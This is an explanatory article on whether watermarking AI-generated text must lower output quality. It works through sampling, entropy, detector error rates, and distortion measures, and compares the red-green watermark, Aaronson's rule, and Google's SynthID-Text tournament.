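# Must a watermark lower the quality of what an AI model produces?

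## What are traceability and output quality?

A watermark in AI output is a hidden statistical signal that lets someone with a secret key recognise text, images or sound as the work of a particular model. The name comes from papermaking. In the thirteenth century papermakers began adding wire patterns to their moulds to identify the mill, and by the eighteenth such marks were a standard protection for banknotes (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, *SoK*, 2024). An AI watermark could help a teacher spot a machine-written essay, or let a developer keep its models' output out of the training data for later ones.

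Marking AI output became a legal duty in the European Union in August 2026, but whether it lowers quality is disputed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported no practical impact on quality in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A month earlier, the blogger Sean Goedecke had called Google's argument for the same technique "suspicious" in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026). Judging between them requires knowing how a model picks its words, because a text watermark is embedded in those choices.

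### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, and a separate routine draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next, while "grey" and "overcast" both have a good one. If the probabilities were, say, 50% for "grey", 30% for "overcast" and 20% for "windy", the routine would take a random number between 0 and 1 and pick "grey" if it fell below 0.5, "overcast" if it fell between 0.5 and 0.8, and "windy" otherwise.

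Developers often adjust the probabilities before the draw. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is called the temperature, then divides each result by their total so that they sum to 1 (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 the three words in the example get 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and at t = 2 they get 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. At t = 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Another method, nucleus sampling (or top-p), keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. When the model gives one token a high probability, that set may shrink to one or two tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

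*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the random number is used only after these steps, at the final selection. A watermark can therefore either alter the probabilities or leave them alone and replace the source of the random number. The temperature and truncation are applied before the selection, so a fair comparison is between the watermarked model and the same model without the watermark, with both settings unchanged, rather than with the raw probabilities.

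Either way, a watermark needs some randomness to work with, and entropy measures how much there is. For a single choice, the entropy in bits is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which is the sum of each option's probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. A choice in which one option has a 99% chance and the other 1% has only about 0.08 bits, so about twelve such choices supply as much randomness as one coin toss. A choice with a single possible outcome has none. The bits add up along a text (strictly, one adds the average entropy of each token given the tokens before it), so 200 tokens that are each as open as a coin toss hold 200 bits, and 200 tokens with a 99%/1% split hold about 16.

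Real writing mixes the two. In a sentence naming Newton's most famous book, only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia", and Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark has no choice of words to influence there. Much computer code also leaves little choice, as does proofreading, where nearly all the words in the result are the human writer's. Anthropic also warns, on its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the mark if the user changes the temperature or the truncation.

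### Ways to trace an output

A provider that wants to trace its model's output has at least two options that do not touch the content at all.

One way to make a file traceable is signed metadata, a note attached to the file. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an alliance of technology and media companies. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, software collects statements about a file (that an AI system made it, for instance), bundles them into a "claim" and signs the claim cryptographically, so that anyone can check where the file came from and whether someone has altered it. This doesn't change the picture or document itself. But the note is easy to lose. According to Anthropic, saving the file again, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can each remove it.

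Text in a chat window has no file to attach the note to. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, point out that C2PA has a scheme for writing the signed note into ordinary text with invisible characters, so that it survives copying and pasting. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which spells out how providers can meet the marking duty, is therefore not quite right to say that free-form text "cannot transport metadata". Constable and Hadley add that the scheme breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns every character its code. The scheme also hardly protects the note from removal, because a program that deletes the invisible characters would delete the note and leave every word in place.

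The other option is to search the provider's logs. The provider stores every answer its model gives. When someone submits a suspect text, the provider looks for the closest match in the store and reports a hit if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This works well on reworded text because a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) describes a test in which a program heavily rewrote answers from a GPT-2 model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, log search caught 97.8% of the rewritten answers, compared with 55.8% for an early watermark. With 15 million texts in the store, it caught 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection modelled on books and 80.4% in one modelled on Wikipedia. It caught fewer than a quarter when passages were only 20 tokens long.

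The main objections to logs are therefore about privacy and coverage, rather than accuracy. The provider has to keep its users' conversations, and a public search service may leak something about them. Each company can search only its own logs, so a complete search requires all of them to cooperate. Nobody has a log of what an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) writes on a private computer. The European Commission's code accepts logging as a supplement, but not as sufficient alone.

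Software that guesses from a text's style whether a model wrote it also leaves the text unchanged, and it needs no file or log. But it offers no guarantee on its error rate, and Zhao and colleagues expect it to become less reliable as models write more like people. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier because it wasn't accurate enough.

A provider would therefore like a mark that stays with the text when it is copied and doesn't require a record of who requested it. A watermark offers both, but it raises a worry about quality because it is applied while the model is writing the answer, whereas metadata and logs are created after the answer is finished.

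A watermarking scheme has three components: a secret number called the key, an embedding procedure, and a detector. The embedding procedure uses the key while the model generates its answer. In Claude's case, it chooses each word using a number computed from the key and the few preceding words, instead of one from an ordinary random number generator. The number comes from a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same key and input, but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Given a text and the key, the detector recomputes the numbers and scores how well the words agree with them. Longer texts give stronger evidence, because agreement on five words could easily be luck, while agreement across several hundred is hard to explain by chance.

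### How often the detector is wrong

The provider chooses a score above which the detector reports a mark, and any choice leaves some errors. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector reports as marked. The detection rate is the share of marked texts that it reports as marked. The detection rate is only informative alongside the false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged every text would have a detection rate of 100%.

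Zhao and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the probability, over the random draw of the key, that the detector flags a given fixed text written without knowledge of that key. This definition is demanding because it covers every such text, regardless of who wrote it or how. If the rate held only for typical prose, the detector might still repeatedly flag writing by people with an unusual style.

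Even a tiny false-positive rate can mislead when marked text is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) considers one million documents, 0.1% of them watermarked, and a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 marked documents but also flags 999 of the 999,000 unmarked ones, so only 47.4% of the flagged documents are marked. If half of the million documents were marked, that share would rise to 99.9%.

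The provider could raise the threshold. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms instead of 999. But the detector would also miss more marked texts, and to catch those the provider would need either longer texts or a stronger signal in each word. Strengthening the signal could reduce the quality of the text.

### What "quality" can mean

People who disagree about whether a watermark does harm are often measuring different things. The strictest approach ignores what readers think and asks how far the watermark moves the model's output from what it would otherwise have been. Write P(x) for the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) for the probability that the watermarked model gives it. The total variation distance is

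$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event, such as "the answer contains the word grey". Zhao and colleagues define distortion as this distance for the worst possible prompt. They average Q over all the keys the provider might have drawn, so a lean towards "grey" under one key and an equal lean towards "overcast" under another cancel out.

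The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$, compares the same two distributions but weighs each change by the ratio of the new probability to the old. If a fair coin is altered to land heads 60% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.03 bits. If the rarer of two options goes from 1% to 11%, the distance is again 0.1, but the divergence is 0.24 bits, about eight times as much, because that option now turns up eleven times as often as before. If the watermarked model can produce an answer that the original never would, the divergence is infinite. This fits the intuition that nudging a choice between two good words does less harm than forcing in a bad one.

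Small shifts also accumulate. Over 200 tosses each of the fair coin and the 60% coin, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sequences is about 0.85. A scheme with low distortion for each token can therefore have high distortion for the whole answer, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

These distances limit how much quality can change under every standard at once. If someone scores answers from 0 to 1 by any standard, the watermarked model's average score differs from the original's by at most the total variation distance. But a large distance doesn't show whether quality has fallen, so someone has to measure that directly. A model that always wrote "overcast" where it used to write "grey" would be far from the original in distribution, but probably no reader would mind.

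Perplexity takes the least computation of these measurements. A reference language model reads the text, and the perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token. At a perplexity of 2, each token is on average as hard to predict as a coin toss. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but it is a crude one. Always choosing the most likely token tends to lower perplexity even though text produced that way tends to degenerate, which is part of why researchers developed nucleus sampling.

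Human ratings come closer to what users care about. For Google's SynthID watermark, raters judged grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. Other researchers save money by having a second language model judge the text. Task scores don't depend on taste. For code, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts runs correctly. All of these measures cover only the prompts researchers tested, and a watermark might lower quality on others.

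Diversity is how much a model's answers differ when the same prompt is repeated, so it cannot be judged from a single answer. Zhao and colleagues imagine a watermark that makes an image model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. Each picture would pass any quality test on its own, and only someone who asked for several would see the problem. A person who wants one email drafted may never notice a loss of diversity, but it matters much more to someone who asks for fifty ideas or runs a program several times hoping that one attempt succeeds.

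Whether a watermark must lower quality therefore involves four questions. How much quality does a single answer lose compared with what the same model would have written without the watermark? How much do many answers lose as a group when the same key is used for all of them? How much entropy must a text contain to carry a detectable watermark, and what happens to the quality of a text with less entropy when it is marked? How much quality, if any, must a provider give up for a watermark that survives editing?

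## What does it cost to favour some words over others?

A provider can put a detectable signal into text by making the model choose certain words more often than it otherwise would. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known scheme of this kind, the red-green watermark. This watermark changes the model's probabilities before each word is drawn, so it can lower the quality of even a single answer. The size of the loss depends on how strongly the provider favours the chosen words and on how many good words the model had to choose from.

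### The red-green watermark, step by step

A language model computes its probabilities from scores (logits), one for each token. A token's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary. Each time the model is about to write a token, the watermarking program does the following:

1. It feeds the preceding token, or the last few, into a hash function, which turns them into a number. In the private version, the secret key goes in as well.
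2. It uses that number to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share of the vocabulary is γ, often one half.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by $e^\delta$. At δ = 2, the default in tests such as those in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026), the factor is about 7.4. In the earlier weather example ("grey" 50%, "overcast" 30%, "windy" 20%), suppose "grey" is red and the other two are green. Then "grey" falls to 12%, "overcast" rises to 53% and "windy" to 35%. The lists depend on the preceding token, so "grey" may well be green the next time it comes up, and the text as a whole doesn't avoid it.

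The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists for each token and counts how many tokens are green. In unmarked text a share γ of them will be green by chance. If G of T tokens are green, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. A threshold of z > 4 gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. Repetition can spoil this calculation: if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name would score high for no good reason. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

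The detector's formula doesn't contain δ, so a provider can favour the chosen words weakly in code and more strongly in prose, or change the strength later, without changing the detector.

A hard version of the watermark bans red tokens outright. With half the vocabulary green, it reaches z = 4 in 16 tokens, whatever the text. But "Obama" has an even chance of being red after "Barack", and if it is red, the model cannot write it. The soft version uses a finite δ to avoid this.

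### What δ = 2 does in easy and hard cases

Suppose that every token is equally likely and half are green. With δ = 2, the probability of a green token rises from 50% to 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or 88%. A text of 100 tokens then has about 88 green ones, and z is about (88 − 50)/5 = 7.6. A text of 28 tokens would reach z = 4 on average.

To get the Kullback-Leibler divergence, write γ′ for the new green probability. The divergence for each token is

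$$\delta\gamma' - \ln\left(1 + \gamma(e^\delta - 1)\right) = 1.76 - 1.43 = 0.33 \text{ nats}.$$

Over 100 tokens, the change in the distribution comes to 33 nats, which is large. (Papers on this subject mostly use natural logarithms, which give nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.) Yet the perplexity under the original model does not change, because every token was equally likely.

Suppose one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%. If both are green or both are red, nothing changes. If only the likely one is green, the unlikely one falls to 0.14%. If only the unlikely one is green, it rises to about 7%. These four cases are about equally common, so the unlikely token's chance rises from 1% to about 2.3% on average. If the unlikely token is a mistake, the watermark adds about 13 mistakes for every 1,000 such choices.

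The provider gets very little evidence in return. The green probability rises only from 50% to 51.7%, so it would take about 14,000 tokens of this kind to reach z = 4 on average. The divergence is only about 0.02 nats per token, but over that many tokens it adds up to nearly 290 nats, about thirty times the 9 nats needed for the same evidence when all tokens are equally likely. The extra green words are also more likely to be wrong.

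Real text falls in between. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, to generate about 500 continuations of news articles, each roughly 200 tokens long. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, an average of 159.5 tokens per text were green, or 80% instead of the ideal 88%. At z > 4, the detector caught 98.4% of these texts, compared with 76.7% at δ = 1 and 99.6% at δ = 5. The misses were mostly predictable texts. In one, the model reproduced a memorised sports interview almost word for word despite the watermark, and the detector missed it, with a z of −1.13.

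The paper also proves a weak limit on the harm. Averaged over the random splits, no token's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1 + (e^\delta - 1)\gamma$, which is 4.2 at these settings, so the average surprise per token can rise by at most the same factor. But perplexity is exponential in surprise, so a perplexity of 4 could rise above 300 without breaking this limit. Any claim that the loss is small therefore has to rest on measurements.

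### The smallest distortion for a given signal

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, treat the tradeoff as an optimisation problem. They fix how much the probability of a green token must rise on average over a text, then look for the smallest average divergence that achieves this. The provider may boost each green token by a different amount at every step.

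The best solution uses the same δ throughout. Within a single step, multiplying the probabilities of all green tokens by the same factor preserves their odds relative to each other, and any other choice would distort those odds without strengthening the signal. Across steps, raising the green probability slightly further adds δ times that rise to the divergence. If δ were 3 at one step and 1 at another, the provider could lower it at the first and raise it at the second, keeping the total signal the same while reducing the divergence. This adjustment stops helping only when the two values are equal.

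The right constant differs from text to text, however. Cai and colleagues contrast a question about the capital of the UK with one about the model's favourite colour. A δ that clearly marks the answer about colour will barely mark the answer about the capital. Their algorithm therefore adjusts δ after each token, increasing it if the rise in green probability was below the target and reducing it if the rise was above the target.

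They tested this with Llama-3-8B on web text. The table gives some of their results. Each adaptive setting is labelled with its target rise in green probability.

| Setting | Divergence per token (nats) | Detection rate at 1 false positive in 10,000 | Detection rate at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1, 50% green | 0.05 | 27% | 9% |
| Adaptive, 20 points | 0.28 | 92% | 91% |
| Adaptive, 30 points | 0.34 | 99% | 98% |
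| δ = 5, 70% green | 0.35 | 99% | 97% |
| δ = 5, 50% green | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |
| δ = 5, 10% green | 1.2 | 100% | 99% |

Detection improves sharply as distortion increases to about 0.35 nats per token, but barely improves beyond that. A well-chosen fixed setting does about as well as the adaptive one here, but it may not work as well on another model. Cai and colleagues found that δ = 2 with half the vocabulary green was close to the best tradeoff for Llama-3-8B but clearly short of it for OPT-2.7B.

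No setting can reduce the divergence to zero and keep the watermark detectable. If the watermarked model had exactly the original distribution under the key in use, no detector could tell the two apart. Cai and colleagues prove that for the rates of false positives and misses to add up to 1% or less, the divergence over the whole text must be at least 3.9 nats. A stricter false-positive rate requires more. By a standard inequality, catching 99% of marked texts at 3 false positives in 100,000 requires at least 10 nats, or about 0.05 nats per token in a text of 200 tokens. (Schemes that leave the distribution unchanged do so only on average over keys, so they don't contradict this.) The worked example's 0.33 nats per token is more than six times that minimum, so there is a good deal of room to lower it by tuning.

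### How far the curve has moved in 2026

Much of that room lies in the choice of γ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had found that a small green list, 10% of the vocabulary (γ = 0.1), worked best. But they were comparing perplexity with the average z, and detection only requires z to pass a threshold. With a 10% green list, a text of 200 tokens can reach a z above 40, and the provider has then distorted the text to raise z further than necessary.

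Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, instead maximised the detection rate for a given divergence, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For high detection rates, the best green share lies just below $n/(n + z^2)$, where n is the number of tokens and z is the detector's threshold. For 50 tokens and a false-positive rate of 5% (z = 1.645), that is about 95%. Such a large share works because the detector in effect tests for missing red words. If 94% of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 50 tokens contains three red words on average and has only about a 4.5% chance of containing none, while the model has to avoid only a small part of the vocabulary at each step. Results from Llama-3-8B support this. At δ = 5, a 10% green list produced a divergence of 1.2 nats per token and a 70% list produced 0.35, with almost the same detection rate.

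Wang and colleagues tested their settings on three very small models, GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, with texts of 50 tokens. They looked for the lowest divergence at which the detector still caught 95% of texts after a tenth of each had been replaced with unmarked text. On web text, their method needed 0.067, 0.080 and 0.067 nats per token respectively. The best settings from a grid search needed 0.117, 0.156 and 0.109, so their method reduced the divergence by 38% to 49%. The adaptive method of Cai and colleagues needed between 0.14 and 0.26. The theoretical minimum for this test is between 0.05 and 0.06, so by this measure there isn't much left to gain.

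Some of the saving may come from a coarse comparison, since the grid held only nine values of γ and five of δ. The test also allows a false-positive rate of 5%, which is too high for accusing students of cheating. At the stricter threshold of z = 4, the formula gives a best green share of about 76% for 50 tokens. The theory also assumes that the green list holds a share γ of the model's probability at every step, which is false when one word has 99% of it. The paper names code as a case where its assumptions may need changing, but it reports the same overall pattern on a larger model, Gemma-2 9B.

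All of this assumes that the provider adds a constant to the green scores. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, examined whether another rule would do better. They give every token a pseudorandom score and look for the probabilities that maximise the expected score, subject to a limit on distortion. When the limit is on the divergence under each key, the solution is exactly the red-green rule. So no other rule does better if divergence is the right measure of harm and the detector simply adds up scores.

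If perplexity is the right measure of quality, a new rule does better than red-green. It picks the token with the highest sum of its pseudorandom score and a multiple of its log-probability. Gloaguen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write 200-token answers to 1,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, and set the false-positive rate at 1%. Red-green had the best detection rate for a given divergence, as the theory predicts. For a given perplexity, which they measured with the larger Qwen3-30B, the new rule detected more watermarked text than every other scheme they tried. However, the new rule makes answers less diverse, because with a fixed key it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

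Better perplexity alone wouldn't be very convincing evidence of quality, since a model that always picks the likeliest words also does well on it. The same doubt applies to an early finding by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that a watermark barely raises perplexity under beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the likeliest. Stronger evidence for the new rule is that it also led to higher accuracy on two sets of coding problems and one of school mathematics in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues.

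A provider can also change the model. *Watermarkability* (Deng, Seif and Xie, 2026) calculates how far a model's probabilities must shift to make 99% of tokens green. The shift is 0.64 nats if the model already gives green words half of its probability, and 4.5 nats if it gives them 1%. The researchers trained a small add-on that moves probability towards green words that suit the context, then applied the smallest δ that reached the target. Compared with δ = 20, which amounts to a ban on red words, perplexity fell by 46.3% on OPT-125M but only 5.2% on Qwen3-8B, where two of the six marking rules showed no improvement. This is a reason to be cautious about gains measured mainly on models of OPT-125M's size, including the 38% to 49% above.

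### How much of this a user would notice

The tradeoff is real for the red-green family, but a provider can tune it, and the loss of quality is often small in a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose. How small it appears depends on the measure. *MarkTune* (2025) found that the red-green watermark raised perplexity substantially but hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The exam result is weaker evidence of a small loss than it seems, because a multiple-choice answer contains very few words for a watermark to alter.

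Researchers have found clearer damage where the arithmetic would lead us to expect it. *WaterSearch* (2025) cites earlier studies that reported worse performance in short texts, in reasoning and in low-entropy tasks. In a short text, the watermark must favour its chosen words more strongly to reach the same z. In a low-entropy text, the model has few good alternatives, so the words that gain probability are more often wrong.

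## How can a watermark leave a single answer's distribution unchanged?

The red-green watermark does harm because it changes the model's probabilities. A provider can instead leave the probabilities unchanged and generate the sampling routine's random numbers with a pseudorandom function of the key and the last few tokens. In the weather example, the routine still picks "grey" whenever the number falls below 0.5, which happens half the time.

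Anthropic compares this kind of watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit, instead of throwing a die. The game plays out no differently, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves could work out where the rolls came from.

A watermark detector usually has neither the prompt nor the model. With the key, it can recompute the number used to choose a word, say 0.62, but without the model's probabilities it cannot work out which word 0.62 stood for. A usable scheme therefore needs a rule for choosing words that leaves evidence the detector can find with only the text and the key.

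### Aaronson's rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found such a rule in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, and first described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He gives every token in the vocabulary its own number r between 0 and 1, which the pseudorandom function computes from the key, the few preceding tokens and the token itself.

If several tokens are equally likely, the program writes the one with the highest r. The choice looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can add up the r values of the chosen tokens and find that the total is suspiciously high. When the probabilities differ, this rule would choose the likely tokens too rarely. As Aaronson explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), the program should instead write the token with the highest $r^{1/p}$, where p is the model's probability for that token.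 A small p makes the exponent large, so an unlikely token needs an r very close to 1 to be chosen.

This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the highest $r^{1/p}$ also has the lowest $E/p$, where $E = -\ln r$. If $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that $E$ exceeds $x$ is the chance that $r$ is below $e^{-x}$, which is $e^{-x}$. $E$ is therefore an exponential variable, like the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, and the chance that $E/p$ exceeds $x$ is $e^{-px}$.

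Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, describe this as a race. Each token runs a lane of length E at speed p, and the program writes the first to finish. Token i finishes at time x with density $p_i e^{-p_i x}$. The chance that all the others are still running at that time is $e^{-(1-p_i)x}$, because their speeds add up to $1-p_i$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives

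$$\int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i x}\, e^{-(1-p_i)x}\,dx = p_i\int_0^\infty e^{-x}\,dx = p_i.$$

Suppose only two words are possible, "grey" with a probability of 0.7 and "overcast" with 0.3, and their values of r are 0.5 and 0.6. Then $0.5^{1/0.7}$ is 0.37 and $0.6^{1/0.3}$ is 0.18, so the program writes "grey", even though "overcast" has the higher r. The program would have written "overcast" if that word's r had been above 0.74.

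The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). Here "grey" contributes ln 2, or 0.69. In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average, so T tokens score about T, with a standard deviation of √T. This total follows a gamma distribution, so a provider can calculate the exact threshold for any false-positive rate, as described in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

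Marked text scores higher because the winning tokens tend to have high numbers. If a winning token has probability p, its number r averages 1/(1 + p), which is 0.59 when p is 0.7 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. A token with a probability of 1 wins whatever its number, so it provides no evidence of a watermark.

If each token is a choice between two equally likely words, it adds 1.5 to the score on average instead of 1. The score then reaches the threshold for 3 false positives in 100,000 after about 83 tokens. If one word has a 99% chance and the other 1%, the average is 1.048, and reaching the threshold takes about 7,000 tokens, about half as many as the red-green watermark needed at δ = 2. The unlikely word's chance also stays at 1%, whereas the red-green watermark raised it to 2.3%.

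Aaronson told AXRP that people were surprised to hear that a watermark need not degrade the output at all. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), he recalled that OpenAI had a working prototype by late 2022 but never deployed it, partly because it feared customers would switch to a rival that didn't watermark its output. The approach has since become the usual one. According to *TextSeal2*, OpenAI now uses a scheme of this type called textGrain, Google's Gemini uses SynthID-Text, and Meta has released TextSeal, which builds directly on Aaronson's rule. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text.

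A drawback of the basic rule is that nothing is random once the key is fixed, so the same prompt always gets the same answer.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's scheme keeps some true randomness in each choice. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks a token:

1. The program combines the last four tokens with the key to get a seed.
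2. From the seed it computes m scores for each candidate token, one for each round of a knockout tournament. Every score is 0 or 1, with equal chances.
3. It draws $2^m$ tokens from the model's distribution, allowing repeats, and pairs them off at random.
4. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners pair off again and compare second-round scores, and so on until one token is left, which the program writes.

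The detector averages the scores of the text's tokens over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text more.

A single match between "grey" (70%) and "overcast" (30%) shows the effect on the distribution. The two words' scores can combine in four ways, each equally likely when the key is drawn at random. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" loses only when both contestants are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.3², or 9%. The table gives the chance that the program picks "grey" in each case, for matches with two and three contestants. For comparison, it also includes the red-green watermark with δ = 2, where a score of 1 means the word is green.

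| Scores of "grey" and "overcast" | Two contestants | Three contestants | Red-green, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 91% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 49% | 34.3% | 24.0% |
| 1 and 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0 and 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 67.9% | 64.6% |

With two contestants, the changes cancel out exactly, whatever the probabilities. If both contestants are the same token, the match makes no difference. Otherwise, each is equally likely to have the better score and win. The match therefore amounts to picking at random between two draws from the model's distribution, so the winner is itself a draw from that distribution. The same argument applies to each later round.

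This fails with three contestants because two of them can be copies of the same token. If the draw is "grey", "grey" and "overcast", then "grey" should win two times in three. But the two copies share a score, so "overcast" wins half of the matches in which the scores differ. Across all matches with this draw, "grey" wins only 58% of the time, and the rarer word wins more often than it should.

In return, the provider gets a stronger mark. In this example, the winner has a score of 1 in 60.5% of matches with two contestants and 65.8% with three, compared with 50% for unmarked text. Dathathri and colleagues call the version with more than two contestants "distortionary". They detected it in substantially more text than they did the red-green watermark, for the same effect on perplexity. Google nevertheless put the two-contestant version into Gemini, after tests with users showed no significant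 loss of quality.

Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments, which would mean drawing more than a billion tokens for every word written. The program can get the same result by multiplying every token's probability in each round by 1 + g − ḡ, where g is the token's score and ḡ is the average score weighted by probability. In the first row of the table, this raises the probability of "grey" from 0.7 to 0.7 × (1 + 1 − 0.7), or 0.91. Later rounds provide less and less evidence because the earlier ones have already used up much of the randomness.

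This arithmetic makes the tournament look a lot like the red-green watermark. *QuantileMark* (2026) distinguishes schemes that transform the sampler's random numbers from schemes that reweight the probabilities at random so that the changes average out. It puts the tournament in the first group, but the table suggests the tournament would fit just as well in the second. Under any one key, SynthID-Text favours some words over others, as red-green does, but its boosts and cuts are the right size to cancel across keys.

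Researchers disagree about whether the tournament or Aaronson's rule leaves more evidence. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect, especially at low temperatures, with little difference when the text had more entropy. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal beats SynthID-Text at every level of diversity they tried, and cite a large 2025 comparison in which Aaronson's rule offered by far the best tradeoff between detection and quality. Each company's scheme did better in its own tests. Google's tests also used a scoring function trained on marked and unmarked text, so they don't isolate the effect of the sampling rule.

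### When the same words come up again

The proofs above cover one token at a time. For a whole answer to keep its distribution, the random numbers at different steps must also be independent. A scheme that computes these numbers from the last few tokens breaks this condition whenever the same tokens recur in the answer.

Suppose the phrase "the weather today was" appears twice in an answer, and both times the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% chance each. With ordinary sampling, the two choices match in half of all answers. Under Aaronson's rule, the second occurrence produces the same numbers as the first, so the choices always match. Each choice is still 50–50 on its own, but "grey" now appears both times in 50% of answers instead of 25%, and the pair's total variation distance from ordinary sampling is 0.5. At worst, the text falls into a loop, because a repeated choice makes the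 next few tokens more likely to repeat too.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, found that the repetition was noticeable in practice, for example when they asked for a list of 20 movies. They therefore argued that Aaronson's scheme is not distortion-free. Other researchers have called it distortion-free because each individual token has the right probability.

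Dathathri and colleagues cleared up some of this confusion by defining several levels of "distortion-free". The weakest covers one token, and the next covers one complete answer. At that second level, the watermarked model must produce every possible answer with the same probability as the original model, averaged over keys. This meaning is more useful because people read whole answers, not single tokens. A still stronger level covers several answers together, and *SOLO* (2026) points out that a scheme can preserve the distribution of each response to a prompt without preserving the joint distribution of the set.

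The usual remedy is repeated context masking. The program keeps a list of the token windows it has already used in the answer. When a window comes up again, the program draws the next token with ordinary random numbers. This leaves the answer's distribution unchanged but makes the watermark harder to detect, because tokens drawn this way carry no evidence of it. In its experiments, Google mostly cleared the list after each answer. Keeping the list for longer would extend the guarantee to several answers, but would weaken detection and require more computation.

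A newer remedy wastes less. If the same window comes up again, the program can continue the race from where it stopped, with a new lane for the winner. In the earlier example, "overcast" had covered 0.30 of a lane 0.51 long when "grey" finished, so it would have 0.21 left to run. Exponential variables are memoryless, so the remaining distances are as random as new ones, whichever word won, and the second choice is independent of the first. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues credit this method to AutoMark, another scheme from 2026, and prove that it preserves the distribution of the whole answer.

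How much this matters depends on how often windows repeat. Meta's researchers left masking out of their main tests in *TextSeal* (May 2026), reasoning that repeats are rare with windows of three or more tokens. By October, Sander and colleagues had written in *TextSeal2* that windows repeat often in code and long reasoning. Both claims may be true for different kinds of text. But a provider that skips masking has a guarantee only for single tokens, and that guarantee is weakest in text where a wrong token does the most harm.

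A longer window would make repeats rarer, but changing one word would then spoil the numbers for more of the words after it, making the mark easier to remove. Aaronson's prototype used runs of five tokens, including the new one.

### A long list of random numbers

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by not using the preceding words. Their key is a long list of random numbers that the provider shares with the detector. The first token uses the first entry, the second token uses the second entry, and so on. A rule they call a decoder turns each entry and the model's probabilities into a token. The only requirement is that, for a randomly drawn entry, the decoder picks each token with the probability the model gave it. One of their two decoders is in effect Aaronson's rule, with each entry holding a separate number for every token in the vocabulary.

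If the list is at least as long as the answer, no entry is used twice, even when a phrase repeats. Each token therefore depends on a fresh random draw, as in ordinary sampling, so the whole answer's distribution is unchanged.

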